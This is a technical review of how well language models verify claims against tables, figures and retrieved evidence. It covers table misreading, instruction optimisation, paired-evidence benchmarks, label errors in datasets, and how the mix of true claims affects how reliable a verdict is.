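In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "data referencing errors" for wrong citations and omissions. They looked for these errors in the written reasoning of nine models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged each response using the table and the correct answer.

The judge needed the correct answer because a plausible response could mislead it. In one case, a model read the Soviet Union's seven gold medals as silver. The judge approved this reading without the answer, but with the answer it noticed that the seven was in the gold column.

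Three annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found 92.7% correct on average. These decisions were all about question answering, so the judge's accuracy on claims is unknown. If the judge wrongly flagged 7% of clean responses and missed 7% of faulty ones, a measured rate of 14% faulty responses would mean a true rate of about 8%.

On SciTab, Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict on 77.5% of claims, and the judge found data referencing errors in 14.1% of its responses. Of the responses with such errors, 65.6% still gave the right verdict. If the percentages cover SciTab's 868 supported and refuted claims, which they fit, then 673 verdicts were right and 122 responses had data referencing errors, 80 of them with the right verdict.

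| Qwen3-8B on SciTab | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data referencing error found | 80 | 42 | 122 |
| None found | 593 | 153 | 746 |
| Total | 673 | 195 | 868 |

Verdict accuracy was 79.5% when the judge found no misreading, 14 points higher than when it found one. If the 122 responses in which it found a misreading had been as accurate as the others, overall accuracy would have been only two points higher. Most of the wrong verdicts must have had other causes, unless the judge missed many misreadings.

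A verdict of "true" or "false" hides misreadings because the checker usually only needs to know which value is larger. In one SciTab response, Qwen3-8B misread two scores that it was comparing with 0.763. It quoted the first, 0.714, as 0.704. The second was another metric's score for Turkish–English translation, 0.762, but the response gave that metric's Chinese–English score, 0.744. Neither error changed the result of the comparison, because both correct scores are also below 0.763.

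Lucky guesses between the two labels also explain some of the correct answers, but they can't explain all of them. On FinQA, where most answers are numbers, Qwen3-8B was still right in 57% of the responses with misreadings. On TableBench, another question-answering dataset, it was right in only 13%.

Even a misquotation that leaves the verdict unchanged matters to someone who copies figures from the explanation.

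#### Which cells did the model use?

In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested table reading more directly. They marked the smallest set of cells needed to judge each of 372 SciTab claims, then asked models for both a verdict and the cells that justified it. On a sample of 100 claims, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 88 but never chose exactly the marked cells. When an F1 score of at least 50% was enough for the cells to count as correct, it got both the verdict and the cells right on 30 claims and only the verdict right on 58.

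GPT-4o did not necessarily guess the 58 verdicts. It had to list cells by row and column number, which is an unfamiliar task, and sometimes more than one set of cells can justify a verdict. When a second person marked a sample of the tables, the two sets of marks had an average F1 of 78%, while GPT-4o's F1 was about 35%.

Giving a model the cells marked as evidence, along with the full table, separates errors in finding the evidence from errors in judging it. Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 rose from 53.2 to 63.0 with those cells, so finding them was part of its difficulty. Qwen2.5 72B's score instead fell from 83.5 to 81.9.

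### Model size, warnings and critics

Yang and colleagues compared models mainly on WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with a data referencing error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, warned in the prompt | 77.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 17.6% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1% | 19.3% |
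| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer of these errors, and most of the improvement came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Across families, size is a poor predictor of the error rate, since Llama 4 Scout had the highest rate in the table despite being one of the largest models. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on table tasks. The training raised its accuracy by 33 points, but its error rate also rose slightly.

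A warning told the model to use only the table, not to omit or miscite anything, and to make sure every value matched. It lowered the error rate by only 1.5 points.

Rechecking its own work doesn't always help a model either. Qwen3-8B was asked to count first-place finishes in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 rows and answered 16 instead of 17. It recounted several times, twice numbering the rows from zero, but skipped the same row each time. Yang and colleagues suggest that after the first mistake a model relies more on its own text than on the table.

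A critic, a second model that looks for data referencing errors, worked better. In one method, the answering model wrote eight responses, and only those in which the critic found the fewest errors were kept. On WTQ questions where some of Qwen3-8B's responses had errors and others didn't, this raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 70.4%. A majority vote of all eight responses scored 70.8%, and a vote of only the kept responses scored 73.5%.

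The other method was to rewrite each faulty passage until the critic accepted it. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.8 points across all WTQ questions. The largest gain was 12 points, for a weaker model on TableBench.

These gains are close to a best case because the critic, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had the correct answers. Those aren't available in ordinary use, so Yang and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter critic to work without them. With this critic, rewriting lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ from 14.0% to 10.1% and raised its accuracy by 1.1 points.

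They tested both critics only on question answering. On SciTab, the counts above suggest that even a perfect critic would improve Qwen3-8B's verdicts by only about two points, although it could improve the model's explanations more.

### Rewriting the instructions

A warning written by hand may be a poor test of what prompting can do. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) used software to search for better instructions. Each search started from the sentence "Verify the given claim against the provided table data" and used 100 training claims.

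They compared three search methods. COPRO proposes new wordings based on the ones that have scored best so far. MiPROv2 also uses the task and training data, and searches the candidates more efficiently. SIMBA finds claims on which the model's answers vary, compares the model's successes with its failures, and adds rules to the instruction.

The models used each instruction in four ways: answering at once, reasoning first, querying each claim's table with SQL (a database language), and writing Python code. The table shows accuracy on 429 SciTab claims before and after SIMBA, with all three labels allowed.

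| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first | Uses SQL | Writes Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 → 58.7 | 64.3 → 62.5 | 61.3 → 58.3 | 57.1 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.9 → 52.7 | 66.4 → 68.8 | 61.5 → 66.2 | 58.0 → 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.6 → 60.6 | 62.2 → 63.6 | 52.9 → 60.4 | 55.9 → 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 65.3 | 69.2 → 70.6 | 64.1 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 61.1 |

The larger models gained most when they used SQL or Python, while Qwen3-8B gained little or got worse. Each score has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. MiPROv2, an instruction search method, gave steadier gains to models that reasoned first. It raised Qwen3-32B from 84.5% to 86.9% on TabFact, a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia tables. The other two datasets were PubHealthTab, on public health, and MMSci, on scientific tables. Qwen3-32B also gained about a point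 on MMSci with MiPROv2's instruction, even though no instruction search used MMSci's claims.

#### Errors by label

Du and colleagues published Qwen3-32B's verdicts on TabFact, grouped by the claims' true labels. TabFact has only supported and refuted claims, so all the false support is the stronger kind, in which the model marks a refuted claim as supported.

| Method | Accuracy | False-support rate | False-rejection rate |
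|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 64.1% | 56% | 10% |
| Answers at once, after SIMBA | 67.6% | 30% | 32% |
| Reasons first | 84.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Reasons first, after SIMBA | 85.2% | 9% | 15% |

When the model answered without reasoning first, the new instruction nearly halved false support but tripled false rejection. Accuracy rose by less than four points, so the instruction had mostly made the model more likely to answer "refuted". Having the model reason before answering helped far more, cutting false support from 56% to 10% even with the original instruction.

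SIMBA's instruction for immediate answers included a rule about order, such as whether a treatment is the first or second alternative. Du and colleagues credit this rule with part of the improvement, because the model correctly refuted 70.6% of false claims containing words such as "first" or "next", compared with 66.1% of other false claims. But both groups had started below 40%, so the increase was almost as large for claims the rule didn't cover, and a general shift towards answering "refuted" explains most of the increase.

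#### What SQL and Python leave unsolved

Having a model write Python doesn't necessarily stop it from misreading tables. When Qwen3-32B wrote code to check SciTab claims, it often copied table cells into the program, which Du and colleagues found prone to mistakes.

SQL avoids some of this copying, but only if the queries run. With the original instruction, Qwen3-32B used SQL on 90% of SciTab claims, and only 42% of its calls succeeded. SIMBA cut SQL use to 35% by instructing the model to skip the query when the answer appears directly in the table.

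Models also confused whether a higher or lower number was better. In a sample of 50 SciTab claims, Qwen3-32B got six right only when it used SQL. Without SQL, it rejected four of these six, all true, because it treated a lower error rate as a worse result. The same mistake would reverse every comparison in the invented table.

Some errors on SciTab come from the dataset rather than from misreading. Of 20 wrong verdicts from the version that wrote Python, 14 involved problems with the data, such as vague claims, missing information or incorrect labels.

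### When the table changes and the claim doesn't

SciTab's refuted claims are rewritten versions of real ones, so their wording could reveal the label. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by editing the evidence instead. Its claims are sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, each supported by a table or figure in the same paper. Annotators altered the table or figure so that it no longer supported the sentence, for example by changing a cell or swapping two names in a chart's legend.

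Their main measure, pair accuracy, is the share of claims that the checker accepts with the original evidence and rejects with the altered evidence, as in the paired test on VitaminC. Random guessing scores 25%. A checker that is right 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 74% (0.86 × 0.86).

*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the development set for a competition based on this dataset. All figures in the table are percentages. In the last column, the models saw both versions of the evidence and had to choose the one that supported the claim.

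| Model | Accuracy, tables | Accuracy, figures | Pair accuracy | Choosing between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 74.4 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 69.9 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 76.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 66.5 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are no longer their makers' newest models. Even so, both failed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

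Every model did worse on figures than on tables, but the gap was only about two points for these two models. The comparison slightly favours tables, because the models received each table as both text and an image. When given only images, o4-mini, an older model, also scored lower on figures (a macro-F1 of 78) than on tables (85).

In a check of 80 items, people scored a macro-F1 of about 88 on tables and 90 on figures. The best models therefore seem close to human level on tables, though the sample is small and the measures differ.

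#### Why the competition scores were higher

The top two teams in the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval competition reached a pair accuracy of 98.1% on the test set. According to the *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), all six top-ranked systems used the fact that the data came in pairs. The best system that judged each item separately scored 73.8%.

Bao and colleagues, one of the two winning teams, found the pairs by looking for identical claims. Their system then labelled the version with the higher support score "supported" and the other "refuted". On the development set, this raised the pair accuracy of a three-model system from 73.0% to 93.5%. Someone checking a real paper has only one version of each table, so the scores without pairing are a better guide to ordinary use.

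A simpler version of this system, which didn't yet use the pairs, gave both versions of a claim the same label in 96 of 352 pairs. It labelled both "supported" in 65 pairs and both "refuted" in 31. Including the three pairs in which it got both labels wrong, it labelled 19% of the false claims "supported" and 10% of the true claims "refuted". The *Overview* reports no clear lean across all the teams' runs, so this lean towards support wasn't general.

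#### Which alterations deceived the models

The next table compares pair accuracy by type of alteration. The o4-mini figures come from judging each version separately, while the SciTrue figures come from the three-model system with pairing, so only the pattern within each column is comparable.

| Alteration | Pairs | o4-mini | SciTrue system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cell values | 183 | 73.2% | 96.7% |
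| Swapped row or column names | 53 | 69.8% | 92.5% |
| Swapped legend entries | 63 | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| Flipped graph | 20 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| Swapped category labels | 23 | 52.2% | 80.4% |
| Exchanged graphs | 10 | 50.0% | 100% |

Changed cells were among the easiest alterations for both systems. Swapped category labels were hard for both, although that result comes from only 23 pairs.

Bao and colleagues argue that most of their remaining errors were unavoidable. If someone swaps two names in a legend, the chart still looks consistent, and nothing in the image shows the alteration. But the checker only has to compare the claim with the chart as labelled, and the swap changes what the chart shows. Their argument works better for claims too vague to tie to a particular legend entry. The *Overview* also says that people can spot most of the mismatches fairly easily without seeing the other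 version.

Some of the other errors came from faults in the data. One alteration made a result more statistically significant, so the claim was still true but was labelled "refuted". The organisers removed several such items after Bao and colleagues reported them.

Adding passages from the paper lowered pair accuracy from 92.2% to 84.3% on claims that needed context, because the passages described the original evidence and hid the change to it.

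#### The order of the claims

Bao and colleagues also found that the development file always listed the supported version of a claim first, so a program could get labels right from the order alone. Using position to break ties raised their system's pair accuracy from 93.5% to 94.9% without improving how it processed the evidence.

The order also hid Claude Opus 4.8's bias towards the version it saw first. When the model compared two versions directly, it chose correctly 97% of the time if the supported version came first, but only 82% if it came second. Nearly every competition run that chose between two versions also favoured the first. Bao and colleagues recommend asking in both orders and accepting the answer only if it stays the same.

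## How much of the measured error comes from the test and not the checker?

In the studies that allow an estimate, poor evidence or doubtful labels account for roughly a fifth to four-fifths of a checker's apparent errors. These faults make checkers look worse than they are. But many test claims are easy to match against a single passage, and checkers would make more errors on harder claims.

### Missing evidence

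Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved documents with gold evidence to separate search errors from the verifier's own mistakes. They compared nine models on four datasets, but the only LLMs they prompted directly were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, both from 2024. Besides AVeriTeC and SciFact, they used ClimateFEVER, which pairs climate claims with Wikipedia sentences, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts with abstracts of scientific papers.

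| Dataset | Llama 8B, retrieved evidence | Gain with gold evidence | Errors removed | Llama 70B, retrieved evidence | Gain with gold evidence | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 52.6% | 16 points | 34% | 70.8% | 14 points | 48% |
| SciFact | 46.3% | 19 points | 35% | 47.3% | 18 points | 34% |
| ClimateFEVER | 42.9% | 20 points | 35% | 44.2% | 22 points | 39% |
| ClimateCheck | 28.2% | 14 points | 19% | 34.5% | 15 points | 23% |

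The shares of errors removed are approximate because the gains and the starting scores come from slightly different search methods. More than half of the errors remained in every case even with gold evidence, although Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck. Better search doesn't guarantee better verdicts. On SciFact, the competition system AIC CTU found 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, while its rival SANCTUARY found 65%, but AIC CTU's macro-F1 was 48 and SANCTUARY's was 70.

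The gains could also be slightly too large. The gold evidence consists of passages annotators marked as supporting or refuting a claim, so an NEI claim may have none. If such claims reached the model with an empty evidence field, the model could infer the label from the empty field alone.

On 63 AVeriTeC claims, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 81% right with no evidence, 38% with retrieved evidence and 87% with gold evidence. Compared with no evidence, gold evidence added only four correct verdicts, while poor search results led to 27 fewer. The model may have remembered some of these public claims from training. When the retrieved passages were irrelevant, it may have answered NEI, which would be a fair reading of the passages but wrong by the dataset's label. Letting it search again when unsure raised its score with retrieved evidence to only 48%. On 55 ClimateCheck claims,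 the differences between the three conditions were much smaller (69%, 60% and 71%, in the same order).

The scores by label fit this explanation for scientific claims. The table shows F1 for the two Llama models with retrieved evidence.

| Dataset | Model | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Llama 8B | 69.0 | 64.7 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| AVeriTeC | Llama 70B | 70.6 | 81.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
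| SciFact | Llama 8B | 37.9 | 31.0 | 54.4 | no such label |
| SciFact | Llama 70B | 42.8 | 38.9 | 52.9 | no such label |
| ClimateFEVER | Llama 8B | 52.6 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 5.6 |
| ClimateFEVER | Llama 70B | 50.6 | 40.5 | 47.6 | 0.0 |

Usmanova and colleagues found that LLMs overused the label "not enough information" (NEI) on scientific and informal claims, where the search often returned relevant passages that did not settle the claim. Labeling supported and refuted claims as NEI lowers the scores for those two labels. On AVeriTeC, models instead overused "refuted". The table omits ClimateCheck because its published scores by label don't match its overall scores.

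#### When the right passage is somewhere in the prompt

Testing a checker with gold evidence can also hide a weakness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected claims from LLM answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on 1,738 of these claims. The table shows the models' macro-F1 scores.

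| What the model received with the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4–49.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| The deciding passage | 69.1–75.2 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| A long extract from the same page | 56.9–67.0 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 45.8–62.4 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| The deciding passage, a date, the question and the full answer | 33.4–37.0 | 71.4 | 75.0 |

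When given only the deciding passage, the six models scored within 8 points of one another. When they had to find it among extracts from several pages, the range grew to 25 points. With a longer extract, GPT-5.1 lost 6.9 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 3.5, while three of the four open models lost between 8 and 12. When the models also had to choose among pages, the open models lost another 5 to 11 points, but the two commercial models lost almost nothing. A test that supplies only the deciding passage would therefore rate the six about equally. Even the extracts were easier than a real search, because they always included the passage that the annotators had cited.

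The last row shows another weakness that tests of isolated claims miss. LLM-jp-4, an open model, labelled 54% of claims as supported without seeing the answers they came from, and 93% when it also saw those answers. Its instructions were to use each answer only to work out what the claim referred to. Only 53% of the claims were actually supported, so with the answers in view it must have accepted at least 85% of the unsupported ones.

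### Wrong and doubtful labels

Sometimes the checker's verdict is right and the dataset's label is wrong, or the evidence allows both. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models examine 40 verdicts scored as wrong, and both models judged 38% of them to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute "most" failures to annotation problems, but this count doesn't support that. The sample is also small, the reviewers were LLMs, and they agreed on only 72% of the cases.

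One of the debatable cases pairs the claim that a protein regulates inflammation with an abstract that uses the word "modulates" instead. The dataset labels the claim "supported", but the model labeled it "not enough information" (NEI). Another is the claim that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras. The evidence confirms this but doesn't address the apparent implication that today's warming is natural. The dataset labels the claim NEI, but the model labeled it "refuted".

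#### Relabelling 14 benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such cases more systematically. They drew 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including HoVer, SciFact and the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, with about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. An LLM had already removed statements it classified as impossible to verify as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept."

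Four LLMs then checked every claim, and at least one disagreed with the dataset's label on about 40% of them. Another LLM reviewed the reasoning behind those verdicts for completeness, coherence and faithfulness to the document, and 344 claims passed all three reviews. Finally, two people read each of these claims with the model's reasoning.

| Finding | Claims | Share of the 344 inspected | Share of all 1,749 |
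|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Wrong label | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Clear model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

In one ambiguous case, the claim was that a betting company had apologised for an offensive tweet. In the document, the company said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Whether this supports the claim depends on what counts as an apology.

Nobody inspected the claims on which all four models agreed with the label, so the true share of bad labels could be higher. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the claims first.

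They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims, and scored other models again. "Apparent error" in the table is 100 minus the macro-F1 score.

| Model | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Apparent error removed | Rank among nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 42% | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 29% | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 47% | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 | 41% | 4 → 3 |
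| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 20% | 9 → 9 |

MiniCheck-7B, the specialised checker, went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind it. Its exact rank means less, because the models ranked third to sixth scored within two points of one another.

The method probably favours general LLMs somewhat, because it corrects a label only when one of four such models disagreed with it, and other LLMs are likely to share those models' judgements. A wrong label that only MiniCheck spotted stayed uncorrected. On the ambiguous claims, o1 scored only 9.4 when judged by the original labels. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, but they had also picked these claims because models disagreed with the labels, which helps explain the low score.

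Part of the remaining error came from labelling rules that the prompt didn't explain, as with the masked numbers in QuanTemp. With nine worked examples, o1's score on the cleaned claims rose from 85.4 to 88.7, and its share of "supported" answers on the ambiguous claims fell from 86% to about 60%.

#### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a share n of the labels in a two-label test is wrong, and that the wrong labels are unrelated to the checker's own mistakes. A checker whose true accuracy is a then scores

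measured accuracy = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n

The second term covers claims that both the checker and the label get wrong. With 6.7% of labels wrong, a checker that is really 95% accurate scores 89.0%, so its measured error rate is more than double its true one. A 75% accurate checker scores 71.7%, a much smaller distortion. Even a perfect checker would score only 93.3%. Label errors therefore matter most when comparing the best models. Usmanova and colleagues suggest treating differences below about 5 points on their datasets as possible label noise.

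The bias can also go the other way. If a checker has learned the annotators' mistakes from training data, wrong labels raise its score.

Wrong labels can also distort the balance between false support and false rejection. After the corrections by Seo and colleagues, 897 supported and 693 unsupported claims remained. The supported group grew even though ambiguous claims were removed from it, so at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". Before the corrections, checkers that accepted those claims had their correct verdicts scored as false support. The true proportion of such errors in the datasets is less certain, because the four models used to identify suspect labels may have leaned towards accepting claims.

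*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern for question answering.

This 2026 paper finds that when automatic labels depend on whether an answer keeps strictly to a reference text, most labelling errors are correct answers marked as hallucinated.

#### Experts make labelling errors too

In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), most of the labelling errors went the other way, with specialists missing errors in the claims. The specialists had PhD-level training and checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. These included 143 claims with known answers, of which 120 contained a planted error and 23 were sound. The specialists labelled only 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%). Even if they mislabelled all 23 sound claims, the other 33 of their 56 mistakes were on claims with planted errors.

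The specialists then reviewed verdicts and reasoning from three successively stronger AI checkers, and the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. But reviewing a model's reasoning can also lead a specialist to abandon a correct answer. In the first round, the specialist had been right and the AI wrong on about 23 claims, and the specialist switched to the wrong answer on four of them. The people who relabelled claims for Seo and colleagues also saw a model's reasoning.

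Huang and colleagues applied their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, to older datasets and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the labels. The review raised the checker's estimated accuracy by about 10 points on SciFact, to 94.7%, and by 11 points on Factcheck-Bench, to 93.0%. This removed more than 60% of its apparent errors on each dataset. These gains are probably upper estimates, because reviewing only disagreements can raise a checker's score but never lower it. Such a review misses claims on which the checker and the label were both wrong.

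### Claims that are too easy

A test can have perfect labels and evidence and still miss a checker's weaknesses. To find out what LLM-AggreFact tests, Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples. They sorted the reasoning into six types, which they had worked out by reading 1,000 examples.

The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, although about half of the examples from one news-summary dataset involved it. Checking a sequence of steps was rarest, making up at most about 0.9% of examples in any component dataset.

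These results may make the benchmark look easier than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 examples on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the dataset's label. The discarded fifth probably includes many of the hardest claims, along with some that have wrong labels. The written reasoning also shows how one model reached its verdict, which may differ from what the claim requires. An example would count as direct matching if GPT-4o-mini got the right label by matching a phrase when it should have combined two sentences.

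The paper concludes that the benchmark contains little numerical reasoning, but the evidence is indirect because none of the six types is specifically numerical. The paper reports that MiniCheck-7B and its own small checker, ClaimTrace, performed close to chance on mathematical claims, so ability on the benchmark did not carry over to them.

#### Counting hops within one document

*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this picture, but it defines a hop differently from HoVer. The researchers used GPT-4o to break documents into simple relations between two entities, then counted each connected relation a claim drew on as one hop. In HoVer, each hop needs a separate document.

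They applied this to supported claims from RAGTruth, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and to the artificial claims generated to train MiniCheck.

| Hops | RAGTruth, text written from data | RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth, answers to questions | MiniCheck training claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
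| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

About half of the RAGTruth claims have more than one hop by this measure. But several relations can appear in the same sentence, so a checker may be able to verify a three-hop claim by matching one passage. The count also leaves out unsupported claims, because their relations may not appear in the document. The two studies are therefore compatible.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether small checkers use all the evidence a claim needs. They took supported claims that depend on at least two sentences in a document and deleted one of those sentences. Three versions of MiniCheck, all with fewer than a billion parameters, still accepted 62% to 66% of the claims they had accepted before. The checkers that Lei and colleagues trained on more connected claims still accepted 46% to 55%. Many "supported" verdicts that had counted as correct therefore didn't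 depend on the full evidence.

#### Labels that the wording gives away

A checker can sometimes score well without any evidence. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each claim, without any documents. On ClimateCheck, it reached 60% accuracy, higher than either Llama model with retrieved evidence. Adding the gains from gold evidence would bring Llama 70B to about 50%, still below both the classifier and the model's own 54% from the claim alone.

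The classifier's macro-F1 was 27 points above random guessing on ClimateCheck but only 6 points above on SciFact. A high score on ClimateCheck may therefore reflect the wording of climate posts more than a checker's ability to compare a post with research.

### Which errors each fault adds or hides

Poor evidence and wrong labels usually lower a checker's score, while easy claims and wording that gives away the answer raise it. These factors also affect false support and false rejection differently.

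| Fault in the test | Usual effect on the score | Effect on the measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search misses the evidence | Too low | Adds false rejections when the checker answers NEI to a supported claim |
| Label is too strict | Too low | Counts correct acceptance as false support |
| Label is too lenient | Too low | Counts correct rejection as false rejection |
| Claim matches one passage | Too high | Hides failures to combine facts or calculate |
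| Wording reveals the label | Too high | Hides failures to read the evidence |
| Test supplies only the deciding passage | Too high for systems that search | Hides errors in choosing between sources |

LLM-AggreFact contains some wrong labels and many claims that need little reasoning, but their effects on a checker's score don't cancel out. The wrong labels may make the score too low as a measure of how well the checker handles similar claims, while the easy claims may make it too high as a guide to claims that need several documents or a calculation.

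## How far can a verdict be relied on?

The same checker's "supported" verdicts can be right 98% of the time on one set of claims and 23% of the time on another, depending on what share of the claims are true. Second checkers, confidence scores and the option to abstain are of limited help, partly because different models tend to misjudge the same claims.

### How the mix of claims changes a verdict's worth

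Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims (q1 = 0.95) and declines to support 85% of the others (q0 = 0.85), where "true" means that the evidence supports the claim. If 200 of 1,000 incoming claims are true, the checker labels 190 of them "supported", along with 120 of the other 800, so 190 of its 310 "supported" verdicts (61%) are right. If 500 of the 1,000 claims are true, 475 of its 550 "supported" verdicts (86%) are right.

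If θ is the share of incoming claims that are true, then

share of "supported" verdicts that are right = θq1 / [θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)]

share of "not supported" verdicts that are right = (1 − θ)q0 / [(1 − θ)q0 + θ(1 − q1)]

| Share of incoming claims that are true | "Supported" verdicts that are right | "Not supported" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (FACTors) | 23% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 61% | 99% |
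| 24.4% (AVeriTeC) | 67% | 98% |
| 50% | 86% | 94% |
| 90% | 98% | 65% |

Two of these shares come from real datasets. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports 221 true claims among 5,000 recent claims in FACTors, and 122 supported claims in a set of 500 from AVeriTeC. Fact-checkers tend to investigate claims they doubt, so true or supported claims are probably much rarer in these datasets than in ordinary text. By contrast, about 90% of the claims in one component of LLM-AggreFact are supported.

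A "supported" verdict multiplies the odds that a claim is true by q1/(1 − q0), which is 6.3 for this checker. Raising q0 from 0.85 to 0.95 would triple that factor, while raising q1 from 0.95 to 1 would increase it only to 6.7. If a fifth of the claims are true, 83% of "supported" verdicts would be right with the higher q0, but only 62.5% with the higher q1. Someone who relies on "supported" verdicts should therefore look first at q0.

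### Estimating how many claims are true

Counting "supported" verdicts is a poor way to find out what share of a chatbot's claims are true. In the first example it gives 31%, when the answer is 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The observed share of "supported" verdicts, p, consists of the true claims that the checker accepts and the other claims that it accepts:

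p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + 1 − q0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the example, this is (0.31 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.16/0.80 = 0.20. The formula requires q0 + q1 to be greater than 1, which means the checker must accept true claims more often than other claims. The formula corrects only the total, so it can't be used to find which 120 of the 310 verdicts are wrong.

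In practice, q0 and q1 are themselves estimates, based on claims that people have labelled by hand. If there are n incoming claims, and the hand-labelled set has m1 true claims and m0 others, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty from the incoming claims, q0 and q1. With 1,000 incoming claims and 100 hand-labelled ones of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true share could be from 12% to 28%. Running the checker on 100,000 claims would narrow the margin only to 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from q0. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the hand-labelled claims between the two kinds, about 159 of the 200 would be claims that are not true, which would also bring the margin to about 7 points.

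If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen incoming claims without using the checker, the margin would be about 5.5 points, smaller than with the correction. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and found none accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is also more worthwhile when one hand-labelled set can be reused for many batches of claims.

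#### Why rates from easy claims mislead

The correction still works if the share of true claims differs between the new claims and the hand-labelled set. But it requires q0 and q1 to be the same in both, and they can differ greatly between kinds of claim. Aarnes and Setty's version of Qwen3-8B, trained only on unedited claims, accepted 96% of true claims and rejected 97% of ordinary false ones. It rejected only 9% of the false claims they created by changing a number in a true claim.

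Suppose this model receives a batch in which 20% of the claims are true and the rest contain such edits. It would label 92% of the batch supported. The correction, based on the rates for ordinary claims, would estimate that 96% of the batch is true. A user would expect 89% of the "supported" verdicts to be right, but only 21% would be. This case is extreme, but rates measured on single-fact claims could mislead users in the same way when the new claims need several hops.

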